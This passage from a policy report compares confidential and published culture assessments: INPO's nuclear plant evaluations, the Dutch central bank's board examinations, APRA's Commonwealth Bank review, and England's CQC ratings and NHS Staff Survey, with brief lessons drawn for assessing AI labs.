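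The public had also lost some information. When a fault at one plant might affect others, the NRC sends the industry a notice that anyone can read. It issued about 90 a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the dropped notices concerned relief valves with wrongly set parts at three plants. Companies have to report such events, so the basic facts were often public already, but the public didn't get the regulator's opinion that the same thing could happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

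### The fight in court

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports. The reports analysed events at plants so that other operators could learn from them, and did not evaluate or grade the plants. INPO compiled them partly from frank comments by plant employees and gave them to the NRC on condition that the agency did not pass them on.

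The NRC refused, relying on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for commercial information that is "privileged or confidential". It argued in a letter turning down another request for such reports that releasing them would make it harder to get information from INPO in future.

Under a 1974 precedent, commercial information counted as confidential only if its release would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information or seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting that test because it could legally force the plants to hand over the reports. The case moved between lower and higher courts for years. In 1991 a panel of appeals judges asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

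That testimony would have been valuable far beyond the case, because much of the argument for secrecy rests on an assumption about what such employees would do. But the full D.C. Circuit set aside the panel's decision and reheard the case. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it ruled by seven votes to four that the NRC could withhold the reports, so the employees' evidence was no longer needed. The majority held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. It thought it "a matter of common sense" that breaking such confidences would discourage people from sharing information.

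Critical Mass warned that an agency and an industry could use this rule to keep information from the public, by having companies volunteer what the agency could have demanded. The group alleged that the NRC had already done this when it dropped a plan for much wider compulsory reporting after INPO offered a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court a year later, argued in dissent that companies could now make a type of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough.

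The older test still applied to information that companies had to provide, until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much food-stamp money was spent at individual shops. The lower courts ordered the figures released because the shops had not shown that they would suffer substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court found no such requirement in the Act. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The vote was six to three (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

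*Argus Leader* therefore gave compulsory submissions much of the protection that INPO had won for voluntary ones. The justices left open whether the government must promise confidentiality. Later Justice Department guidance, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*, does not require such a promise at the time of submission. INPO would qualify either way, because it keeps its reports private and has a written agreement with the NRC.

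### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant to shut down, and neither reactor ran again until 1989.

INPO already knew that the plant was badly run, because confidentiality had given it enough access to see that something was wrong with the management. By Rees's account, it had spent years pressing the company's executives in private and had received promises but little improvement. After the shutdown, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company a scathing letter about its senior managers. The letter reached the directors and, soon afterwards, the press. Within months the company's chairman and president had both left.

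Secrecy seems to have done more harm than good here. It kept INPO's warnings from customers, investors and neighbours who might have pressed the company to act sooner. NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations, but nobody required them to until three years after the shutdown. It is less clear whether publication would have exposed the sleeping operators. They were caught because someone was willing to report them to a regulator, and evaluators are unlikely to find people asleep during a visit everyone expects.

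INPO's letter helped to remove the people in charge when the plant was already closed and losing money every day. INPO had been making similar complaints for years while the reactors were running, so the case is weaker evidence for peer pressure than it is sometimes taken to be.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, where an earlier incident had given warning of Three Mile Island, had another serious failure in the mid-1980s, when its feedwater system stopped working. NRC inspectors had reviewed the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984 and had not anticipated the failure. The agency had known since 1979 that the system needed another pump, but had given the company time to consider alternatives. According to GAO, the NRC decided after the failure that its inspection teams should start with the equipment and examine management when they found a fault.

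In March 2002 workers at the plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had taken years, during which rust-coloured deposits appeared on the lid and staff had to keep changing air filters clogged with rust. Managers put up with these signs and delayed proper cleaning and inspection.

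INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams probably visited while the hole was growing. Either they missed the problem or they raised it without getting the company to act. The public cannot tell which, because INPO does not release the evaluations. Mehran and Spatt make the same complaint about bank supervisors.

Publishing INPO's grade might not have helped, though. The NRC, whose assessments were public, had also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and a favourable grade from INPO would have added to the false reassurance. Publishing detailed findings could have been more useful, because an outside engineer who read about rust in the filters might have asked where the iron was coming from.

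INPO's response shows what a confidential system can do well, although it came after the hole had been found. INPO analysed the lapses in safety culture behind the corrosion and sent recommendations to every US plant. Among other things, it recommended that all managers and supervisors discuss the case and that plants investigate any abnormal sign they could not readily explain. Evaluators then checked each plant's response. In 2004 the industry agreed on safety culture principles, and INPO added them to its evaluation criteria the following year.

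### Forty years of results

US plants have improved since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their former levels. At the end of 2024, the median output was above 93%.

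It is hard to know how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the weaker plants closed. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid breakdowns. Every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. And nobody has tried publishing the grades, so even if INPO deserves much of the credit, it is unclear whether keeping them secret helped.

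INPO now relies less on occasional large inspections. Since 2014 it has monitored plants continuously, and managers receive an updated summary twice a quarter that includes observations on safety culture. Weaker plants get more visits and must agree to recovery plans. INPO has kept the 1-to-5 grade, the exit meeting, and the confidentiality. It publishes some bad news about the industry as a whole, but without naming plants. In the NRC report, it acknowledges that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is finding it hard to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

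### What the system depends on

The companies have a reason to care about each other's grades because an accident at one plant could close the rest. A chief executive who tolerates a badly run neighbour is therefore risking his or her own business. This motive may weaken with time. Few of today's executives were running plants in 1979, and after decades without a disaster, executives may come to think that one is unlikely.

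Limited direct competition also helps. In the 1980s most US utilities had regional monopolies, so a company that learned of another's bad management could not use that knowledge to take its customers. Some utilities now compete to sell electricity, and INPO forbids members to use its information for commercial advantage. The system has survived that change, which suggests it can work with some competition, though perhaps not as much as AI labs face. Plants also have few product secrets to protect from visiting peers, because they all produce the same electricity.

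Even a private grade can cost a company money if its insurer can charge more for a poor one. The companies NEIL insures also own it, so they would all share the loss from an accident and have reason to let it read the reports. The need for insurance also makes it hard for a company that dislikes its evaluation to leave INPO. If assessment were truly voluntary, the company could simply stop inviting the evaluators.

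Finally, a regulator has to be able to shut a plant when private pressure fails, as it did at Peach Bottom. Rees argued that companies listened to INPO partly because of the NRC's power in the background. The NRC also gives the public an independent source of information, since anyone can read its inspection results and the plants' event reports. Partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens", NRC staff have proposed revising the agency's inspection programme to concentrate on the matters most important to safety. If the changes make inspectors less likely to notice a badly run plant, its managers will have less reason to fear ignoring INPO.

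## Why does the Dutch central bank keep its culture findings confidential?

The Dutch central bank, DNB, sends psychologists to study how boards make decisions. It publishes what it learns about boards in general, but not what it finds at any named institution. European law largely requires this, and DNB adds that confidentiality helps it build trust. But DNB also decides whether a person may sit on a board at all, whereas in the US nuclear industry these roles are separate. INPO can embarrass the managers of a badly run plant, but only the NRC can close it. Some Dutch bankers have described holding back in front of DNB despite the confidentiality, partly because they worry about how DNB itself will judge what it sees.

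### How DNB examines a board

DNB began this work in 2010, after the financial crisis convinced it that checking banks' capital and cash was not enough. It mainly examines management boards, which run institutions day to day, and sometimes the supervisory boards that oversee them. An article on the economics site VoxEU counts 52 examinations by 2015, at 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices, which administer companies for their owners. DNB's 2015 handbook for other regulators, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, also gives a total of 52, but its table includes one more insurer and one more pension fund, which makes 54. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at around 70 by early 2017.

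In an examination, the supervisors usually study one important decision, such as a takeover or the launch of a new product. They read the papers, ask board members to assess themselves, survey staff, interview the board members individually and sit in on a board meeting. Colleagues who took no part in the examination then challenge the conclusions. The board receives a confidential report and discusses it with the supervisors, sometimes in painful detail.

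DNB's response depends on how serious the problem is and whether the board accepts that it exists. When DNB finds a risk, it presses the board to deal with it and follows up to check. If the board cannot see that its behaviour is dangerous, DNB tells it what to change and expects quick results. By 2015, some examinations had led to the dismissal of board members.

DNB tried a metric for culture in an early pilot and abandoned it, so it has no equivalent of INPO's 1-to-5 grade that a strong bank could publicize. If DNB published anything about a named bank, it would have to publish its findings, which can be personal. A finding that the chief executive silences the rest of the board identifies that person even if the report leaves out the name.

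### The rule and the reasons for it

*Leading by example*, DNB's 2013 report on behaviour in boardrooms, says the findings about each institution "are and will remain confidential". DNB may publish general findings.

Article 1:89 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act forbids DNB's staff to disclose confidential supervisory information except where the Act allows it. Article 53 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive imposes a similar duty on bank supervisors across the EU. With some exceptions, such as criminal cases, these supervisors may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. DNB's practice of publishing general lessons without names is therefore close to what the directive prescribes.

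The secrecy may not be permanent, however. In *Baumeister* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule for investment firms, after an investor in a fraudulent German company asked to see the regulator's files. The court held that a document is not confidential merely because it is in a supervisor's file, and that commercially sensitive information normally loses its protection after five years. The ruling makes it harder to argue that an old finding must stay secret simply because a supervisor wrote it, although a regulator can still have other grounds for secrecy, such as protecting its methods.

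DNB does name institutions when it punishes them. In June 2025 it announced a €15 million fine for the bank ABN Amro and published a summary of the decision, *Fine for ABN AMRO Bank N.V. for non-compliance with bonus ban* (2025). That case concerned a clear legal prohibition, but most culture findings concern behavior that the law does not clearly prohibit, such as a chief executive dominating meetings.

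DNB argues in a footnote to its handbook that not sharing supervisory information is important for building trust with the financial sector. This is close to Prescott's theory that banks tell a supervisor more when it keeps their secrets. But DNB could not lawfully have published everything, so its practice is weak evidence that secrecy works better. In the same footnote, DNB regrets that confidentiality prevents it from giving other regulators detailed case studies.

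### What general lessons leave out

*Leading by example* draws on examinations of about 30 banks, insurers and pension funds in 2011 and 2012. Most of its practical advice is in a table of problems, their effects and possible remedies. One problem is a chair who opens the discussion with their own view, which discourages objections. The remedies include appointing a devil's advocate and spreading a difficult decision over several meetings, so that the board explores the facts before anyone argues for an option. A director can use this advice without knowing which institution prompted it.

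Customers and investors learn much less from the report, which does not show how many boards had each problem or whether banks did worse than pension funds. It says that some boards lost money after giving too little thought to risks, but not how much they lost or which boards they were. According to DNB, most institutions with high-risk behaviour took decisive action, which implies that some did not, but the public cannot tell which ones.

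The 2015 handbook reports that more than half of the boards DNB assessed had serious problems with their culture. DNB chooses many institutions because it already has concerns about them, so the figure probably overstates the problem in the sector as a whole. The figure also doesn't show which boards had problems, so readers have as much reason to suspect a well-run bank as a badly run one.

Publishing only general lessons protects an institution's identity only if the study covers enough institutions. DNB and the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which regulates conduct, once studied five large banks and insurers to see how well the industry could change. If they had written that staff at one of the five were afraid to contradict the chief executive, people in the industry might well have guessed which one. Regulators therefore have to be vaguer when they study fewer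 institutions. This would severely limit reports on frontier AI labs, since METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered only four companies.

A later report on banks, DNB's *Van reflex naar reflectie* ("From reflex to reflection"), shows how publishing aggregate findings can track change. It found that banks were paying more regular attention to behaviour and culture than in 2010–2015, and that they involved more people in decisions. Some had set up departments to monitor and influence behaviour. These findings are useful signs of a trend, but DNB had spent years asking for these changes, and readers have only its word that they happened. Readers also can't tell how many banks set up such departments.

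### What bankers told researchers

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people: DNB supervisors, senior executives at supervised institutions, and lawyers and consultants who advise those institutions. They asked interviewees about their experience of the supervision, whether it worked and how to improve it. They invited people widely and interviewed everyone who accepted, so the sample is not representative, and bankers with bad experiences may have declined. One large bank declined after the request reached its executive board.

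The researchers promised not to name anyone they quoted, but DNB's management still refused to let them publish any quotations from its staff, so the researchers quoted the bankers directly and only paraphrased the supervisors.

DNB opens each examination with a meeting meant to establish trust and openness. The bankers disagreed about how openly boards behaved after that. One recalled that the members forgot the observers after five minutes. A chief executive had to ask colleagues during a meeting why they were acting so strangely. That board had settled its disagreements before DNB arrived because it feared that the supervisors would misinterpret them. Conley and colleagues point out that this is odd, because DNB considers open disagreement a sign of health. A consultant described clients who postponed sensitive subjects rather than discuss them in front of DNB.

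Several bankers were also worried about their jobs. Candidates for a board seat must pass a "fit and proper" assessment, and DNB can reassess a sitting director. The culture supervisors insisted that their work had no direct connection to these assessments, though some admitted that concerns could reach the colleagues who handle a bank's routine supervision. One thought a culture examination could in principle trigger a reassessment, but said this had never happened. Many bankers did not believe the two were separate, and one regarded "every meeting with the DNB" as part of the assessment.

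Supervisory boards had started to ask tougher questions under the programme, and a lawyer who had advised many boards thought much less would have changed if directors had not believed their positions were at stake. The same fear that makes people say less may therefore also lead institutions to fix more problems. Publication is supposed to have both effects, but here they appear even though the central bank publishes nothing about named banks.

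Conley and colleagues wonder whether trust would grow more easily if DNB could promise that culture findings would never affect a director's assessment. They doubt that a regulator could keep such a promise, since it can hardly ignore serious concerns about someone who runs a bank. An assessor with no power over anyone's career could promise more, but would need another way to get problems fixed.

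None of the bankers quoted in the study gives fear of publicity as a reason for holding back. But every institution in the study was guaranteed confidentiality, so the bankers had no reason to expect publicity, and the interviews cannot show whether people would have said less without the guarantee.

There is little firm evidence on results either. In one case, DNB persuaded a chief executive who was wrong for the job to leave, and the executive later thanked it. In another, a bank's board member reacted angrily to the report, but two years later the bank had made the proposed changes. At a third institution, DNB returned to find little change and lasting resentment. A consultancy that DNB cites reached favourable conclusions after speaking to outside experts, board members at nine institutions and other interested parties. Conley and colleagues also heard mostly positive reactions but consider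 the programme's tangible effects unproven. They add that Dutch business is unusually accustomed to settling things by discussion, so the approach may not work as well elsewhere.

### The letter that leaked

In March 2015 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad obtained a confidential letter that DNB had sent to ABN Amro the month before. The Dutch state had owned the bank since the financial crisis and was preparing to sell shares in it. DutchNews' *Central bank warns ABN Amro on corruption risks* (2015) summarised the newspaper's first story, which was about how the bank handled corruption risk in its Russian business. NL Times' *ABN Amro out of Central Bank's control* (2015) relayed a second story, published three days later, which said DNB thought the bank knew too little about its directors' private interests and outside positions. The newspaper also put the letter online.

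The finance minister explained in written answers to parliament that the letter followed an inquiry into corruption risks at a group of banks and insurers (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2015). Although this was not a culture examination, the letter was subject to the same supervisory secrecy. DNB does not share such letters with a bank's shareholders, even when the shareholder is the state. The letter had been on the newspaper's website for a week when the minister told parliament that he did not have it and would not ask for it.

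The leak gave the public some of the benefits of publication. Members of parliament asked what was wrong and when the bank would fix it, and the minister passed on fairly detailed answers. For example, the bank had lacked a policy on corruption risks from third parties, but it had now written one that would take effect in mid-April.

But a leaked letter is a poor substitute for a published report. ABN AMRO objected in *Incorrect reporting by Het Financieele Dagblad* that the findings on directors' interests came from a 2013 study and that it had since solved the problems. Its supervisory board had approved stricter rules in May 2014. The minister repeated this account but left it to DNB to judge the bank's controls, and the public had no newer DNB assessment to check the account against. A planned publication could have included the bank's response and DNB's view of the fixes.

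The minister put off the decision on the share sale on 26 March, two days before the first story about the leak, because of irregularities at the bank's Dubai office and public anger about executives' pay. The leak did not cause the delay, but the letter raised questions that added to the reasons for waiting.

The leak broke confidentiality, but it is unclear how much harm it did. When the minister wrote, nobody knew who had leaked the letter, and he gave no sign that banks had become less open with DNB. The leak shows at least that an assessor cannot guarantee confidentiality once it has sent a written report to a large organisation.

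NL Times' *ABN Amro managers sound alarm over inadequate leadership* (2018) reported that 21 senior managers at ABN Amro had written to DNB and the AFM to warn that the bank lacked leadership and might implode. The chief executive replied that some employees were disappointed about not getting the jobs they wanted. DNB had been investigating the bank's management culture for some time, so it was well placed to know who was right, but its secrecy rule prevented it from telling the public.

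### Australia publishes a bank's failings

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, must also normally keep what it learns about them secret. It made an exception for Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank. In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over more than 53,000 alleged breaches of money-laundering law, most of them late reports of large cash deposits. APRA appointed a three-person panel that included its own former chairman to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability, and announced at the start that it would publish the panel's final report.

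The report came out on 1 May 2018. The panel concluded that years of financial success had made the board and senior executives complacent about risks that did not show up in the accounts, such as breaches of the law, and that a collegial culture had discouraged people from challenging one another. It made 35 recommendations. The bank gave APRA a legally binding undertaking to carry out a repair plan, and APRA made it hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, so it had to fund more of its business with shareholders' money.

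The prospect of publication evidently did not stop the panel from reaching detailed, unflattering conclusions. But the bank was already facing public accusations when the panel began, so it had less to gain from hiding its problems than a bank with a clean reputation would. The report also did not cause a run on the bank, though nobody seriously doubted that the bank was solvent.

Outsiders could also follow the bank's progress, because it published an independent reviewer's progress reports. APRA removed half of the extra capital requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to publicity, because the bank faced other pressures. The capital requirement gave it a financial reason to act. It also agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty in the money-laundering case, and a royal commission was questioning bank executives in public around the same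 time.

The report was useful to other institutions because it was specific. APRA asked the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against it. National Australia Bank, one of the four largest banks, published its self-assessment in November 2018. Many other institutions still kept theirs private, probably because the assessments were the institutions' own accounts, with no common score and no outside assessor to confirm them, so publication by one put little pressure on the rest.

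APRA summarised the 36 self-assessments in 2019 without linking findings to named institutions, much as DNB does. It then told three large banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac, to hold an extra A$500 million of capital each. National Australia Bank had published its self-assessment, but its requirement was no smaller than the other two banks'. In November 2019 the financial intelligence agency sued Westpac over more than 23 million alleged breaches of money-laundering law. Many of these dated from before the published report on Commonwealth Bank, which could not have prevented them, so the case does not show that other banks ignored the report's lessons.

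## What have published ratings and staff surveys done in English hospitals?

England publishes much of the kind of information that the Dutch central bank keeps secret. Since 2014, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) has published grades for hospitals, care homes and family doctors, based partly on leadership and culture. The National Health Service (NHS) also asks its staff every year whether they would feel secure raising a concern, and publishes the answers for each NHS trust, the type of public body that runs hospitals and ambulance services. Unlike the CQC's grades, which are an outsider's judgment, the survey results show what staff think without an assessor's interpretation.

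### How an inspection becomes a grade

The CQC adopted its grading system after a public inquiry into appalling care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. Inspectors assess whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. They give each of these five areas one of four grades (outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate), then combine them into an overall grade.

The CQC assesses culture mainly under its "well led" question, which covers whether an organisation's leaders encourage learning and promote "an open and fair culture", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024). A hospital's overall grade is therefore a poor guide to its culture, as is INPO's single number for a nuclear plant. The grade for a whole trust is a better guide. Healthcare Management's *CQC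 confirms scrapping of overall trust ratings* reports that the CQC no longer gives trusts an overall rating and grades only their leadership. That grade also covers management and governance, but it comes closer to a public rating of culture than anything in US nuclear power or Dutch banking.

Before publication, the CQC sends the provider a draft so that it can challenge factual errors, but the provider has no editorial control. According to the King's Fund, a health think tank, the provider is then legally required to display its grades. A hospital therefore can't withhold a bad grade the way a company can when disclosure is voluntary.

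### Did care improve?

*Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance*, a 2018 evaluation by the King's Fund and Alliance Manchester Business School, was the first major study of the system. Between 2015 and 2018 the researchers interviewed 170 people in six areas of England, including hospital and care staff, inspectors and patients' groups. They identified eight ways the CQC could affect a provider and found examples of each.

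Inspections had much of their effect before the inspectors arrived. One trust discussed its values and behaviour with staff, while other providers put their energy into getting through the inspection instead of improving care. An inspection visit prompted one mental health trust to set clearer objectives and review them regularly. Afterwards, other NHS bodies sometimes helped with problems the inspectors had described. In one area, people had known that a family doctors' practice was performing badly but lacked the evidence or power to act. The CQC then inspected the practice and closed it.

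The researchers also found that relationships between inspectors and the people they inspected strongly affected how well the system worked. One mental health provider met the CQC regularly, described its own difficulties and received spoken feedback. This is only one example, but it shows that an organisation can be frank in private with an assessor that will later grade it in public.

The researchers found less encouraging results when they compared routine data on emergency departments, maternity services and doctors' prescribing before and after inspections. The effects were small and mixed. They cautioned that such data may not capture what regulation changes. A before-and-after comparison also misses improvements that a hospital makes while preparing for an inspection, because they happen before it.

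In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Evaluating the effect of external inspections of the Care Quality Commission*, Castro (2018) partly dealt with that problem by looking for changes after both the announcement of an inspection and the inspection itself. Castro used an interrupted time series, which projects an existing trend forward and compares the real figures with it. If patient falls were already declining by 1% a month, for example, only a faster decline or a sudden drop would count as a possible effect of the inspection.

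The thesis covered seven measures at acute hospital trusts: falls that caused harm, pressure ulcers, mortality, long waits in emergency departments, long waits for treatment, whether patients felt that staff treated them with dignity, and how many staff left. Castro concluded that inspections were not associated with better care. A few changes were statistically significant but probably too small to matter to patients. Comparing inspections before and after the 2013 reform that introduced the grades did not change the conclusion. Castro estimated that an inspection cost a trust between £169,691 and £418,136 in resources.

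These results give little support to the idea that a public grade gets many more problems fixed. But comparing the old and new regimes can't isolate the effect of publication, because bigger and more expert inspection teams arrived with the grades. The seven measures also don't capture culture well. For example, a hospital might record more falls for a while because its nurses have become more willing to report accidents.

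The King's Fund and Manchester researchers also checked whether routine data could have predicted the grades. The CQC used a large set of indicators, called Intelligent Monitoring, to decide which providers to inspect first. These indicators had little or no correlation with the grades that acute trusts and family doctors later received. The researchers took this as a warning against relying on such data to decide where to inspect. If they are right, the data cannot replace inspections either. The weak correlation could also mean that the grades were unreliable, and later complaints about inconsistent inspections make this more plausible.

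### Who acts on a grade

Publication can put pressure on a provider only if somebody uses the grade. The same evaluation found little sign that parents used maternity ratings. The number of women using a maternity service barely changed after it was rated "inadequate".

Ratings seem to influence the choice of care home more than the choice of maternity hospital. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) cites a CQC survey in which 76% of respondents had considered an inspection report and rating when choosing a home, and one in ten had changed their choice after checking them. The survey relies on people's own accounts, whereas the maternity figures record actual behaviour, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. A difference is still plausible, because families often pay for care homes themselves and can compare several, while a woman in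 labour usually wants a hospital nearby.

Penelope Dash, who reviewed the CQC for the government, also heard that institutions act on its ratings. Councils may refuse to sign contracts with a poorly rated care home, and hospitals may refuse to discharge patients to it. A head of quality at one care home provider said that banks would not lend without the CQC's approval. Dash added that ratings affect whether organisations can recruit and keep staff. Much of the pressure seems to come from a few institutions that can withhold money or patients, similar to the pressure a nuclear plant's insurer puts on its owner.

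That pressure can also distort behaviour. Dash heard that some care homes turned away new residents after 4pm because they believed the CQC would mark them down for accepting anyone so late. The CQC said it had no such requirement. The people turned away stayed in hospital beds that others needed. A trust's chief executive told Dash that simply adding staff would bring a better rating but "wouldn't necessarily improve care".

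### Grades that went out of date

A public grade stays on display until the assessor replaces it, and the CQC fell badly behind on inspections. It inspected 15,757 places in 2019 and 6,734 in 2023. The pandemic caused the initial fall. One of the CQC's senior executives told Dash it was "bonkers" that the organisation then restructured its teams, replaced its software and introduced a new assessment method at around the same time.

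By July 2024, overall grades were almost four years old on average, and the oldest grade for an acute hospital dated from June 2014. Outstanding grades were nearly five years old on average and inadequate ones about one year old, because the CQC returns sooner to places it has concerns about.

Some grades were older than they appeared. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had an overall rating dated 2023, but three of the five grades it was based on were from 2019. Dash wrote that combining inspections from different years "cannot be credible or right".

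Slow reinspection was also unfair to organisations that had improved. In 2015 the CQC took an average of 142 days to reinspect a provider rated "requires improvement". By 2024 it took 360. A care home could fix everything the inspectors had criticised and still be losing contracts most of a year later because of its old grade. A confidential assessment can go out of date too, but fewer people rely on it, and they may know enough about the organisation to notice. An assessor that publishes grades has to reinspect often enough to keep them accurate, which is expensive.

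Providers also complained that ratings were inconsistent. Companies with many care homes told Dash that some of their weaker homes received better ratings than their best ones. These companies had an obvious interest in criticising the CQC, but some inspectors also said they did not know how it calculated its ratings.

The method the CQC began introducing in late 2023 was meant to make grading more transparent. It divided the five questions into 34 statements about good care, which inspectors scored from 1 to 4 using up to six kinds of evidence. On average, an assessment covered only about nine of the 34.

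The Care Quality Commission (CQC) is now undoing much of this. In *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026), it announced that it would drop the scores and have inspectors judge each of the five questions as a whole. It will again publish descriptions of what each grade looks like, with a separate framework for each main type of care. Mills & Reeve's *CQC consults on sector specific assessment framework for hospitals and specialist care* (2026) reports that the draft for hospitals is 64 pages long. Relying on judgement should avoid false precision, but different inspectors may judge the same hospital differently. Respondents to the consultation asked for better training and clearer guidance.

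The CQC's progress has been uneven. Its chair left unexpectedly in March 2026, soon after it had lost its chief executive (Adebowale, 2026, *CQC must speed up its efforts to improve or lose further credibility*). By late August it had completed more than 9,600 assessments, ahead of its target of 9,000 by the end of September, according to its *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*. It had also changed its priorities to deal with old ratings and services it had never assessed, but it was still testing the new frameworks. *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (NHS Alliance, 2026), a survey of trust leaders published in November, found that many of the problems from 2024 persisted, although some leaders said that reports were faster and better and that relationships with local inspectors were more stable.

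### What the regulator's own staff said

Dash's review was also a published assessment, and much of what it found concerned the culture of the CQC, which itself grades other organisations on openness. CQC employees, union representatives and some executives said their leaders had not listened when they warned that the new method, software and team structure would cause trouble. One member of staff described willing colleagues who were "just point blank ignored and isolated".

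CQC staff were willing to talk to Dash despite the prospect of publication. Dash received more than 125 emails from them. After an interim report came out in July 2024, Dash spoke to many more employees before finishing the full report that October, so those employees had good reason to expect publication.

Staff may not always be this open. The CQC was already in visible trouble, as Commonwealth Bank was when the Australian regulator's panel arrived, and many CQC employees had tried to get the problems fixed internally, so they probably wanted publicity. Dash also identified the people she quoted by role only. That protects an inspector better than an executive, since the review included interviews with just six CQC executives and 16 other senior leaders, and their colleagues may well have guessed who said what.

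### A staff survey that anyone can read

The NHS Staff Survey has run every year since 2003. All 206 trusts in England have to take part, though individual employees can decline. In autumn 2025 the organisers invited more than 1.5 million people and 766,285 replied, according to the *2025 NHS Staff Survey National results briefing* (2026). The response rate was 49%, down from 51% a year earlier.

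Anyone can look up a trust's staff survey results online. Each trust gets a report with up to five years of answers, set beside the best, average and worst results among similar trusts, according to the Survey Coordination Centre's guide to the data, *NHS Staff Survey 2025*. Managers answer some questions more favourably than other staff, so the statisticians adjust for the mix of jobs. Otherwise, a trust could look better just because more of its managers replied.

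The survey includes four questions about raising concerns, which are listed in the Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025). Two are about whether staff would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice and whether they feel safe to speak up about anything that worries them. The other two are about whether they are confident that the organisation would address what they raised. This distinction is useful to an assessor of culture because people may keep quiet out of fear or because they think speaking up is pointless, and the two problems need different remedies.

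In the latest results, 71.1% of staff said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. The charity Patient Safety Learning points out that more than 200,000 respondents did not say so, though some of them gave a neutral answer. Almost 39% did not agree that they are told about changes made after someone reports an error or near miss. In the Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026), the researcher Lucina Rolewicz noted that staff had become less confident that their organisations act on concerns.

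The NHS Staff Survey publishes its results without identifying who answered. Staff send their replies directly to an outside contractor, and the hospital trust sees only summaries. Each questionnaire carries a personal number, which the contractor uses to send reminders, prevent people from answering twice and assign each reply to the right department, according to the survey's *FAQs*. Because the contractor could use that number to trace replies, staff have to rely on it to keep their answers confidential.

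The organisers also withhold any result based on fewer than ten replies. With a 49% response rate, a team needs about 21 members before its results are likely to be published. A safety team of 15 would typically return seven replies, so its results would be withheld.

A result based on ten replies can still reveal what individuals answered. If all ten people in a group say they would not feel secure raising a concern, their manager knows how each person answered. Someone might also work out a hidden result by subtraction. Suppose 25 people in a department reply and ten say they feel unsafe. If a published figure shows that four of the 16 nurses feel unsafe, then six of the other nine staff must too, even though the survey withholds that group's result. The weighting makes this calculation less exact, and the public dashboard for each trust allows only one breakdown at a time, which limits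 the results a manager can combine. An AI lab that published survey results for small teams would need similar precautions.

### Does publication change the answers?

Every trust's results are public, so the survey cannot easily show whether people would answer differently if the results were kept private. NHS England also runs a separate survey of staff in family doctors' practices, and it sends each organisation its own results without publishing them. But these practices are much smaller than hospitals and choose whether to join, so comparing the two surveys would reveal little about the effect of publication.

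Some staff may answer too favourably to protect their trust's reputation. Others may answer too harshly in the hope that a bad result will force managers to act, especially since the CQC uses the survey as evidence when it rates trusts. According to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*, the results also help the CQC decide where to inspect. Managers receive their trust's results before the public does, which gives them time to plan improvements or prepare a defence.

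According to NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), none of the survey's 21 sub-scores improved in 2025 and two got worse. The share of staff who would be happy with the standard of care if a friend or relative needed treatment fell from 67.7% in 2021 to 62.8% in 2025. This trend does not suggest that managers have become steadily better at getting staff to give flattering answers, but there could still be a constant amount of exaggeration, or pressure at particular trusts. The figures also provide little support for the idea that publishing staff views makes an organisation improve, though the results might have been worse without publication.

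The survey is more current than the CQC's grades. Staff answer in the autumn and the results come out the following March, and anyone can see whether a trust is improving. But like other staff surveys, it seldom shows why a score is low, so somebody still has to visit the trust to find out.

### One word or several

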